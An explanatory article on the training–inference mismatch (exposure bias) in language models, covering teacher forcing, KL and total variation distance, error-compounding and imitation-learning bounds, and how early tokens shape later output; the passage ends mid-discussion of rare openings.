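# Training–inference mismatch in large language models and its effect on output sensitivity to initial context

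## Training on real text and generating from the model's own text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. For most of its training, the sequence comes from existing text. When people use the model, the software appends each token the model produces to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in, so within a few steps the model is continuing its own text. Researchers call this difference the training–inference mismatch, where "inference" means running a model after training.

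The mismatch could affect a whole output. If a model goes slightly wrong in its first few tokens, every later prediction is based on text that its training may never have covered, and those predictions may go wrong as a result. Outputs do depend a good deal on how they begin, and a reworded prompt or one different token near the start can lead to a different answer. Some of this sensitivity is appropriate, since a page that begins "Once upon a time" should not continue like one that begins "Dear Sir". An explanation of the sensitivity therefore has to separate how much comes from the mismatch from how much a perfect model would also show.

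### One sentence in training and in generation

Take the sentence "The tea is cold", with each word as one token. The chain rule of probability writes the probability of the sentence as a product:

$$P(\text{The tea is cold}) = P(\text{The}) \times P(\text{tea} \mid \text{The}) \times P(\text{is} \mid \text{The tea}) \times P(\text{cold} \mid \text{The tea is})$$

The words to the right of each bar are the prefix, which is all the tokens the model conditions on when it predicts the next one. Any prompt comes at the start of every prefix. The factorisation is exact for any distribution over text, so a model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of every sentence right.

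Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the tokens of the training text as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which turns the product into a sum over positions:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the text. If the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.0001 and the loss is 9.2 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Half of the loss, 4.6 nats, comes from "tea".

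When the model predicts "is", its prefix is "The tea", as in the sentence, even if the model gave "dog" a far higher probability than "tea" after "The". Training penalises the model for the low probability of "tea" and then continues from the correct word, so the model gets no practice from this sentence at continuing "The dog". Fixing every prefix in advance has a large practical benefit, because it lets a transformer (the network design behind current language models) process all the positions of a text in parallel.

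Generation has no text to follow, and it runs as a loop. The model computes a distribution over the next token, a decoding rule picks one token, the software appends that token to the prefix, and the loop repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourites. At temperature $\tau$ the rule raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

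$$p_\tau(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that after "The tea is" the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "hot", 0.3 to "ready" and 0.2 to "cold". Greedy decoding always produces "hot". Sampling produces "cold" one time in five at temperature 1 and about one time in ten at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. With either method, the model bases its next prediction on the text including the chosen token, and the generation loop never goes back to revise that token.

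### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Feeding a network the true previous value instead of its own output is much older than large language models. Williams and Zipser named the practice teacher forcing in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). They worked on recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, and described the technique as already in frequent use. They defined it as replacing a unit's actual output with the "teacher signal" in later computations, a definition quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*. It is like an exam with linked parts in which the teacher gives the student the correct answer to the first part before the student starts the second. One mistake then doesn't spoil the whole paper, but the student never practises continuing from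 a wrong answer.

In the opposite arrangement, free-running generation, each chosen token becomes input for the next step. In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) compared the internal states of recurrent networks in the two modes. In a voice-synthesis model, the states occupied clearly separate regions by step 500. The free-running network was therefore operating under conditions absent from its training, although different internal states do not necessarily produce worse output.

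Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that when a model generates text, a wrong token can put it in a state far from those it visited in training, where it can easily make more mistakes. They acknowledged that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already noticed the problem. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to the data and never to its own predictions. They traced one remedy, letting a model use its own predictions during training, to Daumé and colleagues (2009).

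Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, made the connection with that older literature exact. In imitation learning, a program learns to act from the recorded decisions of an expert. Plain copying of those decisions works well as long as the program stays in the situations that the expert recorded, and may fail once it drifts out of them. Put "prefix" for "situation" and "next token" for "decision", and the copying procedure is teacher forcing. Arora and colleagues then compare two totals:

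$$L_{\text{teacher forcing}} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{real text}}\, \ell(s) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{free-running}} = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{model}}\, \ell(s)$$

In both totals, $s$ is the prefix at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $\ell(s)$ measures how far the model's next-token distribution after $s$ is from the right one. The totals differ only in where the prefixes come from. Training lowers the first total, but the quality of the output depends on the second.

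If a model has no error on any prefix, both totals are zero. By the chain rule, its free-running text then has exactly the same distribution as real text, so the mismatch disappears. The mismatch can therefore do harm only by exposing errors the model already has. The first total can still be low while the second is high, if the errors occur on prefixes that are rare in real text but common in the model's own text. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) takes a similar position. It treats exposure bias as a problem of generalising to unseen sequences, which the usual likelihood scores do not reveal, and does not fault the standard training method.

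"Exposure bias" refers both to the mismatch and to the loss of quality attributed to it. Nobody disputes the mismatch, which follows from how training and generation work, but the loss of quality is an empirical claim, and findings on it differ. Arora and colleagues found that errors accumulate over the course of a text, whereas He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured a limited effect that did not seem to grow with length.

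### Models that also train on their own samples

Developers use teacher forcing for only part of a current model's training. Pretraining on a very large corpus uses it throughout, and so does supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) gives a fine-tuning loss that conditions every target token on the true history, whereas in use the model has only the history it generated.

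The training examples can also come from another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model, often by training on text that the teacher generated. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) points out, in its discussion of earlier work, that the mismatch remains because the student in use continues its own text, not the teacher's. Here, "real text" means any text that the model being trained did not generate itself.

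Reinforcement learning departs from the textbook picture because the model trains on whole responses that it generates. A reward function scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the version with automatically verifiable rewards as a dominant approach to improving reasoning. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) explain in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that its on-policy form assumes the current model sampled the responses on which it trains. Under that assumption, the model trains on prefixes that it produced itself, including its mistakes, at least on the kinds of task the developer chose. Arora and colleagues took their measurements on GPT-2, which had no reinforcement learning stage,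 so their results do not automatically apply to models that had one.

Engineers who build these reinforcement-learning systems also use "training–inference mismatch" to mean that the program that samples responses and the program that computes updates give slightly different probabilities to the same token. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace this gap to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. Li and colleagues add the effect of outdated weights in the sampler. Exact arithmetic and synchronised weights would remove this gap but would not affect exposure bias.

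In practice, decoding also favors likely tokens more than plain sampling does. For a small DeepSeek reasoning model, Qi and colleagues used the recommended temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling at 0.95, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to 95 percent. Such rules keep unlikely tokens out of the prefix, which keeps it closer to ordinary text. He and colleagues mostly avoided them because higher-quality prefixes could hide the effect they were trying to measure.

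### Two measures of distance

Measuring how much an output changes with its opening requires a distance between probability distributions. Suppose only "hot" and "cold" can follow "The tea is". In the distribution of real text, $P$, each has probability 0.5. The model's distribution, $Q$, gives 0.9 to "hot" and 0.1 to "cold".

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. For distributions over tokens it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

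$$d(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w |P(w) - Q(w)| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4$$

The distance $d$ runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcome. If a fair coin toss decides whether a token is drawn from $P$ or $Q$, the best possible observer can identify the source from that token with probability $(1 + d)/2$, which is 70 percent here.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with $P$ supplying the weights:

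$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)} = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

Like total variation distance, KL divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, but it has no upper limit and is not symmetric. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.37. If the model gave "cold" zero probability, the KL divergence from $P$ would be infinite, while the total variation distance would rise only to 0.5.

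KL divergence is the natural measure for training because training reduces it. The model's average loss after this prefix is 1.20 nats. Of that, 0.69 comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, and the other 0.51 is the KL divergence. The $\ell(s)$ of Arora and colleagues is the same quantity with $P$ replaced by an oracle, the reference distribution against which researchers compare a model. The true distribution of text is unknown, so in practice researchers use a stronger or fine-tuned model as the oracle. Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia articles.

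Both measures apply to whole continuations as well as single tokens, and two standard facts connect them. First, the KL divergence between whole continuations is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over real prefixes, which is exactly the teacher-forcing total. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. So if a model's teacher-forcing loss after some opening is close enough to the minimum, its free-running continuations from that opening must also have nearly the right distribution. This condition is strict for long texts, because every token adds a term to the sum.

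### Expected dependence and excess sensitivity

The opening context of an output is its prompt and the first few generated tokens. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two opening contexts, such as a question with correct punctuation and the same question typed carelessly. $P_x$ is the distribution of real continuations of $x$, and $Q_x$ is the distribution of continuations the model generates when each new token is conditioned on $x$ and the model's own earlier tokens.

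A perfect model of text would treat the two questions differently, because careless typing is evidence about who is writing and where, and answers on a casual forum differ from answers in a textbook. So $d(P_x, P_{x'})$ is usually above zero, even when the two openings have the same meaning. This is expected dependence, and any model that has learned the text well will reproduce it. Only dependence beyond this level counts as excess sensitivity.

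Total variation obeys the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. (KL divergence does not obey it, which is why total variation is the better tool here.) Going from $Q_x$ to $Q_{x'}$ by way of the two true distributions gives

$$d(Q_x, Q_{x'}) \;\le\; d(Q_x, P_x) + d(P_x, P_{x'}) + d(P_{x'}, Q_{x'})$$

The distance between the model's outputs on $x$ and $x'$ is at most the true distance plus the model's errors on $x$ and $x'$. The excess sensitivity, which is the model's distance minus the true distance, is therefore at most the sum of the two errors.

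In an invented example, the answer to each question is either "yes" or "no". In real text, "yes" follows the careful question 30 percent of the time and the careless one 35 percent, a true distance of 0.05. The model answers "yes" 20 percent of the time to the careful question and 60 percent to the careless one. Its errors are 0.10 and 0.25 and its outputs differ by 0.40, so the excess is 0.35. This is the maximum under the inequality, reached because the model says "yes" too rarely to the careful question and too often to the careless one. If it instead said "yes" to the careless question 10 percent of the time, its error there would still be 0.25, but its outputs would differ by only 0.10 and the excess would be 0.05.

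Errors make excess sensitivity possible but not certain. Low sensitivity doesn't show that a model is good either, because a model that gives the same stock reply to every prompt has no sensitivity and a very large error.

The inequality does not distinguish errors caused by the training–inference mismatch from other errors. When the opening is only a prompt, the model predicts its first token from a prefix that contains none of its own text, and it can still get that token's probabilities wrong. Exposure bias accounts only for the further error that arises as generated tokens enter the prefix. A model could therefore show large excess sensitivity to a reworded prompt even if exposure bias contributed very little.

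Dependence on the initial context can also be unwanted without being "excess". Even a perfect model of text would show some dependence on how a factual question is punctuated, but someone who asks an assistant that question wants the same answer regardless, and a developer may train for that.

### Common openings and strange ones

The training loss is an average over the training text, so each opening counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the KL divergence for short continuations, averaged over all openings, is $\varepsilon$, then an opening that makes up a share $w$ of the data has a divergence of at most $\varepsilon / w$, because no opening can contribute a negative amount. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 nats, an opening that makes up a tenth of the data has a divergence of at most 0.1 nats and, by Pinsker's inequality, a total variation error of at most about 0.22. For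 an opening that makes up one millionth of the data, the bound on the divergence is 10,000 nats, which doesn't limit the total variation error any further than its maximum of 1.

Actual models do far better on rare openings than this arithmetic requires. They generalise from common text, and almost every long prompt is new to them, but the training objective does not ensure this generalisation. *SequenceMatch* (2023) makes the same criticism of maximum-likelihood training, which weights sequences by their frequency and gives no guidance outside the data. Theoretical guarantees tend to assume that this problem does not arise. The bound on exposure bias in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) requires a constant $C$ such that no prefix is more than $C$ times as frequent under any blend of the teacher's and student's distributions as it is in the teacher's own text. This condition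 fails if the student can generate a prefix that the teacher never would.

A very strange opening poses a problem beyond a lack of training, because the true distribution of continuations can be undefined. That distribution is the probability of the opening and continuation together, divided by the probability of the opening. If the opening has no probability in real text, this is zero divided by zero. When He and colleagues gave a model trained on Wikipedia a string of random words ending in "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person", it produced text about "New Canterbury City" and the vice president of a political party. It is hard to say whether that was an error, because no body of writing shows how such a string should continue.

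An oracle can be used to compute numbers for a case like this, but it is extrapolating too, and a different oracle could give a different estimate of how much of the sensitivity is excess. He and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their measurements by using an existing model as a stand-in for real text. That model's next-token probabilities are available after any prefix, however odd, so the comparison is always well defined, but the "real" text in those measurements is the output of a language model.

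## How an early error spreads or dies out

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, argued that language models are bound to fail on long outputs. Suppose a model has a probability $e$ of producing a wrong token at each step. The probability that an output of $n$ tokens contains no wrong token is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which falls towards zero as the output gets longer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, repeat the usual example: with an error rate of 1 percent, a 100-token output is correct about 37 percent of the time. At 1,000 tokens the figure is about 0.004 percent.

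The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent, so a mistake at one position does not make a mistake at another more likely. The second is that the output cannot recover from an error, so one wrong token makes the whole output wrong, whatever comes after.

Assuming that errors are independent conflicts with the idea of exposure bias, because it implies that a wrong opening token has no effect on later tokens and that the model does as well after its own text as after real text. Long outputs would still fail, but not because of the training–inference mismatch. If errors do cause further errors, they cluster, and the formula that assumes independence no longer holds. For example, if errors come in runs of ten while the average rate stays at 1 percent, a 100-token output contains a tenth of a run on average. About 90 percent of outputs then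 contain no errors, and the rest contain about ten each.

Whether a model can recover from an early error depends on the task. A wrong digit midway through a long multiplication usually ruins the answer, but a clumsy word doesn't ruin a story. A model can also write a correction. Arbuzov and colleagues point to cases where later tokens revise an earlier interpretation, so the error rate falls partway through an output.

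Their own proposal separates a small number $k$ of "key" tokens, which depend on distant context or on facts, from the rest, which the nearby words almost determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements that put key tokens at roughly 5 to 10 percent of text. That alone doesn't remove the exponential decline. If 9 percent of tokens are key tokens with an error rate of 1 percent and the others are never wrong, a 1,000-token output is correct 40 percent of the time, but a 10,000-token output is correct only 0.01 percent of the time. The decline slows in the long run only if the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the output length, $n$. With 100 key tokens in 10,000, for example, the output is correct 37 percent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize this slower growth. They call their framework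 "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Part of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. Sampling several solutions to a mathematics problem and taking the most common answer raises accuracy considerably. Uniform compounding of errors could produce this gain, although they argue that it could not. If each solution is right 37 percent of the time and the wrong solutions all end in different answers, the most common answer will usually be the right one.

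In their account, the text continues as before after a minor slip, such as a poor synonym. After a wrong key token, the following tokens fit the mistake, and the result is fluent but wrong. How much an early error matters therefore depends on how easily the text can recover from it.

### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

LeCun's formula gives the share of outputs that contain any error. An older result, from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010), concerns the number of errors and allows one mistake to cause others. The paper studies programs that learn to copy an expert's decisions and derives a bound on their losses that grows with the square of the task's length.

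Let $\epsilon$ be the program's average error per step in the situations that the expert visits, and let $T$ be the number of steps. The program's regret is the extra loss it incurs when it acts alone, compared with the expert. Arora and colleagues write the result as

$$T\epsilon \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; T^2\epsilon$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the two limits are 0.1 and 10.

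Until its first mistake, the program is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so its error rate there is the one measured in training. The chance that it makes a first mistake at some point in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case it never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong, with a loss of 1 per step and at most $T$ in total. Multiplying this loss by the chance of a first mistake gives the upper limit of $T^2\epsilon$. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem with only three states in which losses do grow this way.

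The lower limit describes the case where errors do not accumulate, but a model can in principle do better. The text it generates may be simpler than real text and limited to phrases the model handles well. Its average error per step is then lower in free-running generation than under teacher forcing.

Arora and colleagues apply both limits to language models, measuring error as the KL divergence from the oracle. The argument for the upper limit doesn't apply to this measure, because it is valid only when the error per step is at most 1, and KL divergence has no maximum.

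A made-up two-token example violates the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. In real text the first token is "x" once in a million times, but the model produces "x" one time in a hundred. After any other first token, the model predicts the second perfectly. After "x", it gives the only correct next token a probability of 0.000045, a loss of 10 nats. Under teacher forcing, the loss from the first token is about 0.01004 nats, and the loss from the second is 10 nats multiplied by one in a million, or 0.00001. The average $\epsilon$ is therefore about 0.005, and $T^2\epsilon$ is 0.02. In free-running generation, the loss from the second token is 10 nats multiplied by one in a hundred, or 0.1. The regret is 0.11, more than five times the supposed maximum.

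A weaker bound does hold if the divergence after any prefix is at most some number $B$. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between real prefixes and the model's own prefixes is at most $\sqrt{T\epsilon/2}$. Changing from one set of prefixes to the other can raise the average loss per step by at most $B$ times that distance, so

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; T\epsilon + BT\sqrt{T\epsilon/2}$$

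This is useful only when $B$ is small. The near-quadratic growth that Arora and colleagues measured in GPT-2 is therefore an empirical observation that no theorem supports.

### A two-state example with recovery

A simple illustration shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose a text is always in one of two states, normal or abnormal. At each token, a normal text becomes abnormal with probability $\varepsilon$, and an abnormal text returns to normal with probability $r$, the recovery rate. If $p_t$ is the probability that the text is abnormal after $t$ tokens, then

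$$p_{t+1} = (1-p_t)\,\varepsilon + p_t\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon-r)\,p_t$$

Now compare two outputs from the same model, one that begins with a wrong token and is abnormal from the start, and one that begins normally. The term $\varepsilon$ is the same for both and cancels out when one equation is subtracted from the other. The difference between their probabilities of being abnormal starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor at every step:

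$$\text{effect of the wrong opening token after } t \text{ steps} = (1-\varepsilon-r)^t$$

The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Its last column gives the share of abnormal tokens in a very long output, $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+r)$, which does not depend on the opening.

| Recovery rate $r$ | Effect after 10 steps | Effect after 100 steps | Long-run abnormal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 100% |
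| 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.00001 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.0008 | practically 0 | 2% |

With no recovery, the effect after 100 steps is 0.37, the same as in LeCun's example. The output with the bad opening never improves, so the effect shrinks only because the output that began normally is also likely to go wrong. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the effect disappears within a few words because the bad output returns to normal.

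Recovery also determines whether errors grow quadratically with length. If $r$ is zero, an output that begins normally has on average 0.53 abnormal tokens in its first 10 and 1.97 in its first 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the average. If $r$ is 0.5, the averages are 0.18 and 0.37, and the growth is close to linear.

Even a perfect model would show some of this effect, because human writers make slips and go off on tangents, and real text takes a while to return from them. If real text returns with probability 0.5 at each step and the model's text with probability 0.1, the effect after five steps is 0.03 in real text and 0.56 in the model's. The model's excess sensitivity is the difference, 0.53. A model can also recover too quickly to match human writing, for example by dropping every digression after one word.

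The example is heavily simplified, since actual errors have different recovery rates and the chance of recovery may fall the longer a text has been abnormal. He et al. found that language models recover to some extent, so a rate of zero would be too pessimistic for the models they tested.

### Why the training loss barely measures recovery

A developer can learn very little about $r$ from the teacher-forcing loss alone. Suppose real text becomes abnormal once in 20,000 tokens and, once abnormal, has a probability of 0.5 of returning to normal at each token. About one token in 10,000 then follows an abnormal prefix. Suppose also that a model trained on this text becomes abnormal and returns to normal at the same rate, 0.01 per token.

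After an abnormal prefix, the model gives a return to normal a probability $r$ of 0.01 when the true probability is 0.5, a KL divergence of 1.6 nats. Such prefixes are so rare in the training text that this error adds only 0.00016 nats to the average loss per token. The model also leaves the normal state too often, which adds about 0.01 nats. Raising $r$ to 0.5 would therefore remove less than 2 percent of the excess loss, but it would reduce the abnormal share of long outputs from 50 percent to 2 percent.

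Experiments have found a similar gap between loss and behaviour. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training procedure, which computes each update to a network's weights from a small random batch of examples. When they trained networks by behaviour cloning, the imitation-learning counterpart of teacher forcing, the updates hardly changed the cloning loss, but the reward over long runs rose and fell sharply. They traced these swings to unstable feedback, in which each action affects the next input and the effect of a tiny difference in the weights grows over many steps. Averaging the weights over successive updates, with recent ones counted more heavily, worked surprisingly well as a remedy, while many standard remedies did not. They found both the problem and the benefit of averaging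 in language generation too.

Those experiments show that two versions of a model with almost the same loss can behave very differently once their outputs become their inputs. The disturbance is in the weights rather than the opening context, so the experiments don't measure sensitivity to a prompt.

Generated text can also drift without any disturbance. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured entropy rate, the average unpredictability of each new token. A perfect model's output would have the same entropy rate as real text at every length. In the models they tested, which included transformers and an older kind of recurrent network, the rate rose dramatically as the output got longer, even in models with state-of-the-art prediction scores. They also described a slight correction to the model's predictions that reduces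 the drift, and it improved the ordinary prediction score as well.

A perfect model would not drift, so the drift is certainly a model error, but its cause is less certain. The text could become increasingly unpredictable because it leaves the normal state and rarely returns, as in the two-state example. However, the entropy rate alone can't be used to locate the first error or separate its effect from that of later errors. The models also date from 2019, so the size of their drift can't be used to estimate the drift in current models.

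### A limit on the error of the whole output

Although the training loss barely measures recovery, a low enough loss limits the damage. The excess losses of the individual tokens add up to the KL divergence between whole texts, so an excess of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.1 nats over 100 tokens. By Pinsker's inequality,

$$d(P, Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 100}{2}} \approx 0.22$$

Any bad outcome, such as a text that ends in nonsense, can be at most 22 percentage points more frequent in the model's output than in real text, however badly the model recovers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea in terms of quality. If a rule scores every output from 0 to 1, the total variation distance is the most that the model's average score can fall below that of real text under any such rule.

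This limit grows with the square root of the length. It is 0.45 at 400 tokens and reaches 1, where it no longer rules anything out, at 2,000. With an excess of 0.02 nats per token, it reaches 1 at 100 tokens. Nobody can check directly which case applies to a large model, because we don't know how much of its loss comes from the unpredictability of real text.

Quadratic growth is compatible with this limit because the growth is in the number of wrong tokens, while the limit applies to the share of outputs that go wrong. Suppose a model rarely leaves the normal state and never returns once it has left. When the output doubles in length, the share of outputs that go wrong about doubles, and so does the number of tokens that can go wrong in each of them. The total number of wrong tokens therefore about quadruples.

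### The horizon-independent result

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, extended this kind of reasoning to learning from a limited number of examples. They consider cloning with the logarithmic loss, which for text is ordinary next-token training. The learner sees $n$ complete sequences from an expert and selects, from a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies (rules for choosing the next action), the one that makes those sequences most probable. Each sequence has a total score between 0 and $R$. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

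$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not include the number of steps, called the horizon. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 example sequences, a maximum score of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.014 whether the sequences have 50 steps or 500.

The proof avoids compounding by treating each sequence as a unit. Ross and Bagnell start from an average error per step and must allow for each error to spoil all the steps after it. Foster and colleagues instead consider the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. A sequence with a disagreement can lose at most its whole score, $R$, however many mistakes follow.

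For the bound not to depend on length, three conditions must hold. The set of candidate policies must include the expert's policy (realizability). The total score must stay within a fixed range, as it does when a proof is simply right or wrong. If each token can earn a point, $R$ and the bound grow with length, though only linearly. The model must also use the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each position, longer sequences mean many more candidate policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length and so does the bound.

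Human text also violates the assumption of a deterministic expert, since people continue the same sentence in different ways. For a random expert, Foster and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. The bound still doesn't depend on length if the total score has a fixed range. If every token earns a point, the number of examples needed can grow with the square of the length. The growth becomes linear under a condition similar to recovery, which is that any single action changes the expert's expected future score by only a limited amount. No method can improve on these bounds for every set of candidates, even one like DAgger, in which the expert corrects the learner in situations the learner has reached.

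Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training an imitator with the same network design as its expert, which guarantees realizability. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed the same. Regret was largely independent of the horizon in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk. As the horizon grew, regret fell slightly in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, and rose slightly in a simple driving game.

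In the one text-generation task, regret rose with the length of the string instead of staying flat. A small GPT-2-style transformer had to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the correct order. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to longer strings requiring a more complex policy. As a proxy for complexity, they used the size of the expert network's weights, which also rose with length. Their explanation fits the theory, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from errors that accumulate during generation.

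### When the model cannot represent the data

Realizability is the hardest of these conditions to defend for natural language, because it would require some setting of the model's parameters to reproduce the distribution of all human text exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues examine what happens without it, a case called misspecification. They show that training can then select a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor that grows with the length, even with unlimited data. (Their measure of error is squared Hellinger distance, which is also zero for equal distributions.)

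One of their constructions is simple enough to work through. Let each output have 100 tokens. One opening in a thousand, called "y", should lead to the output "b b b ...". About 23 percent of openings, called "x", and all the remaining openings should lead to "a a a ...". Training has only two models to choose from:

- Model A is perfect except after "y", where it gives each correct "b" a probability of only 0.1.
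- Model B is perfect except after "x", where it produces a wrong first token one time in five and then continues correctly.

Model A gets almost every "y" output wrong, so 0.1 percent of its outputs contain an error, compared with 4.6 percent for model B. Yet training selects for model B because its average loss is lower. After "y", model A has a loss of 2.3 nats at each of 100 positions. Since "y" occurs in one output in a thousand, this averages 0.23 nats per output. Model B's mistake affects only one position and averages 0.05 nats. With longer outputs, model A's loss would be higher, so training would select for model B even if its mistake were more common.

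In this construction, model B makes a single mistake and recovers at once, although Rohatgi and colleagues' name for the effect, "error amplification", can suggest that one wrong token leads to another. The dependence on length arises when training selects a model, before generation begins. Poor results on long outputs therefore do not prove that errors feed back through a model's own tokens.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up losses token by token can always avoid a factor proportional to sequence length. Their proof uses a data distribution whose difference from the best model shrinks exponentially with length, and they name this as a weakness. Comparing the probabilities of whole sequences avoids the factor but requires a calculation that is impractical for large models. For one simplified class of models, they show that no fast algorithm can do much better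 than next-token training, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

How misspecification is measured also matters. The horizon-independent bound from Foster and colleagues still holds for an imperfect set of candidates if the best candidate is close to the expert under a stricter measure, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something the expert does. Model A fails that test after "y". It is an open question which measure best describes the gap between a large language model and human text.

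### Wrong first tokens that training never corrects

A model may fail to learn data even if it could represent that data perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this with a route-finding task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. The task uses a "path-star" graph, which has several arms that meet at a central start node. The prompt lists the graph's connections, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one arm, and the model has to write out the nodes on the path to the goal.

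The only hard step is choosing the first node after the start, which requires the model to look ahead and find the arm that leads to the goal. Under teacher forcing, the prefix already contains the correct first node when the model learns to predict the next one, so the model can look up which node is connected to the previous one and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to plan, and the first node becomes practically impossible to learn.

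At inference, such a model has to guess an arm, and it then follows that arm to its end without error, even if it is the wrong arm. With five arms, it would be right one time in five on average. The failure occurs on the same kind of graph that the model saw in training, so an unfamiliar prompt is not the cause.

To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the correct earlier nodes from the input during training, which made the cheat impossible. Some models then learned the task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that this method did not work consistently but still counts the result as further evidence that teacher forcing is responsible.

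*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists exposure bias as a further consequence, since the model makes a mistake at the hard token and later errors may follow from it. But exposure bias can't explain the first mistake, which happens before the prefix contains any generated text. The rest of the path also depends on the first node because a path that enters the wrong arm can only continue along it. A perfect model would have the same dependence but would choose the right arm. The whole answer therefore depends on one early token, but almost none of that sensitivity comes from the model conditioning on its own text.

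### Rare openings

The guarantees of Foster and colleagues and of Rohatgi and colleagues are averages, like the training loss, so common openings count for more than rare ones. Model A, for example, is right 99.9 percent of the time overall but wrong almost every time after "y".

Researchers who study sensitivity usually choose an unusual opening on purpose, for instance by replacing the first word of an answer with a wrong one. In the two-state example, suppose again that real text becomes abnormal once in 20,000 tokens and then has a 1 in 2 chance of returning to normal at each token. Suppose also that a model becomes abnormal once in 1,000 tokens and then has only a 1 in 100 chance of returning at each token. The model's excess loss is about 0.001 nats per token, the value for which the sequence-level bound at 100 tokens was 0.22. Of its 100-token outputs that begin in the normal state,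 fewer than 10 percent ever leave it.

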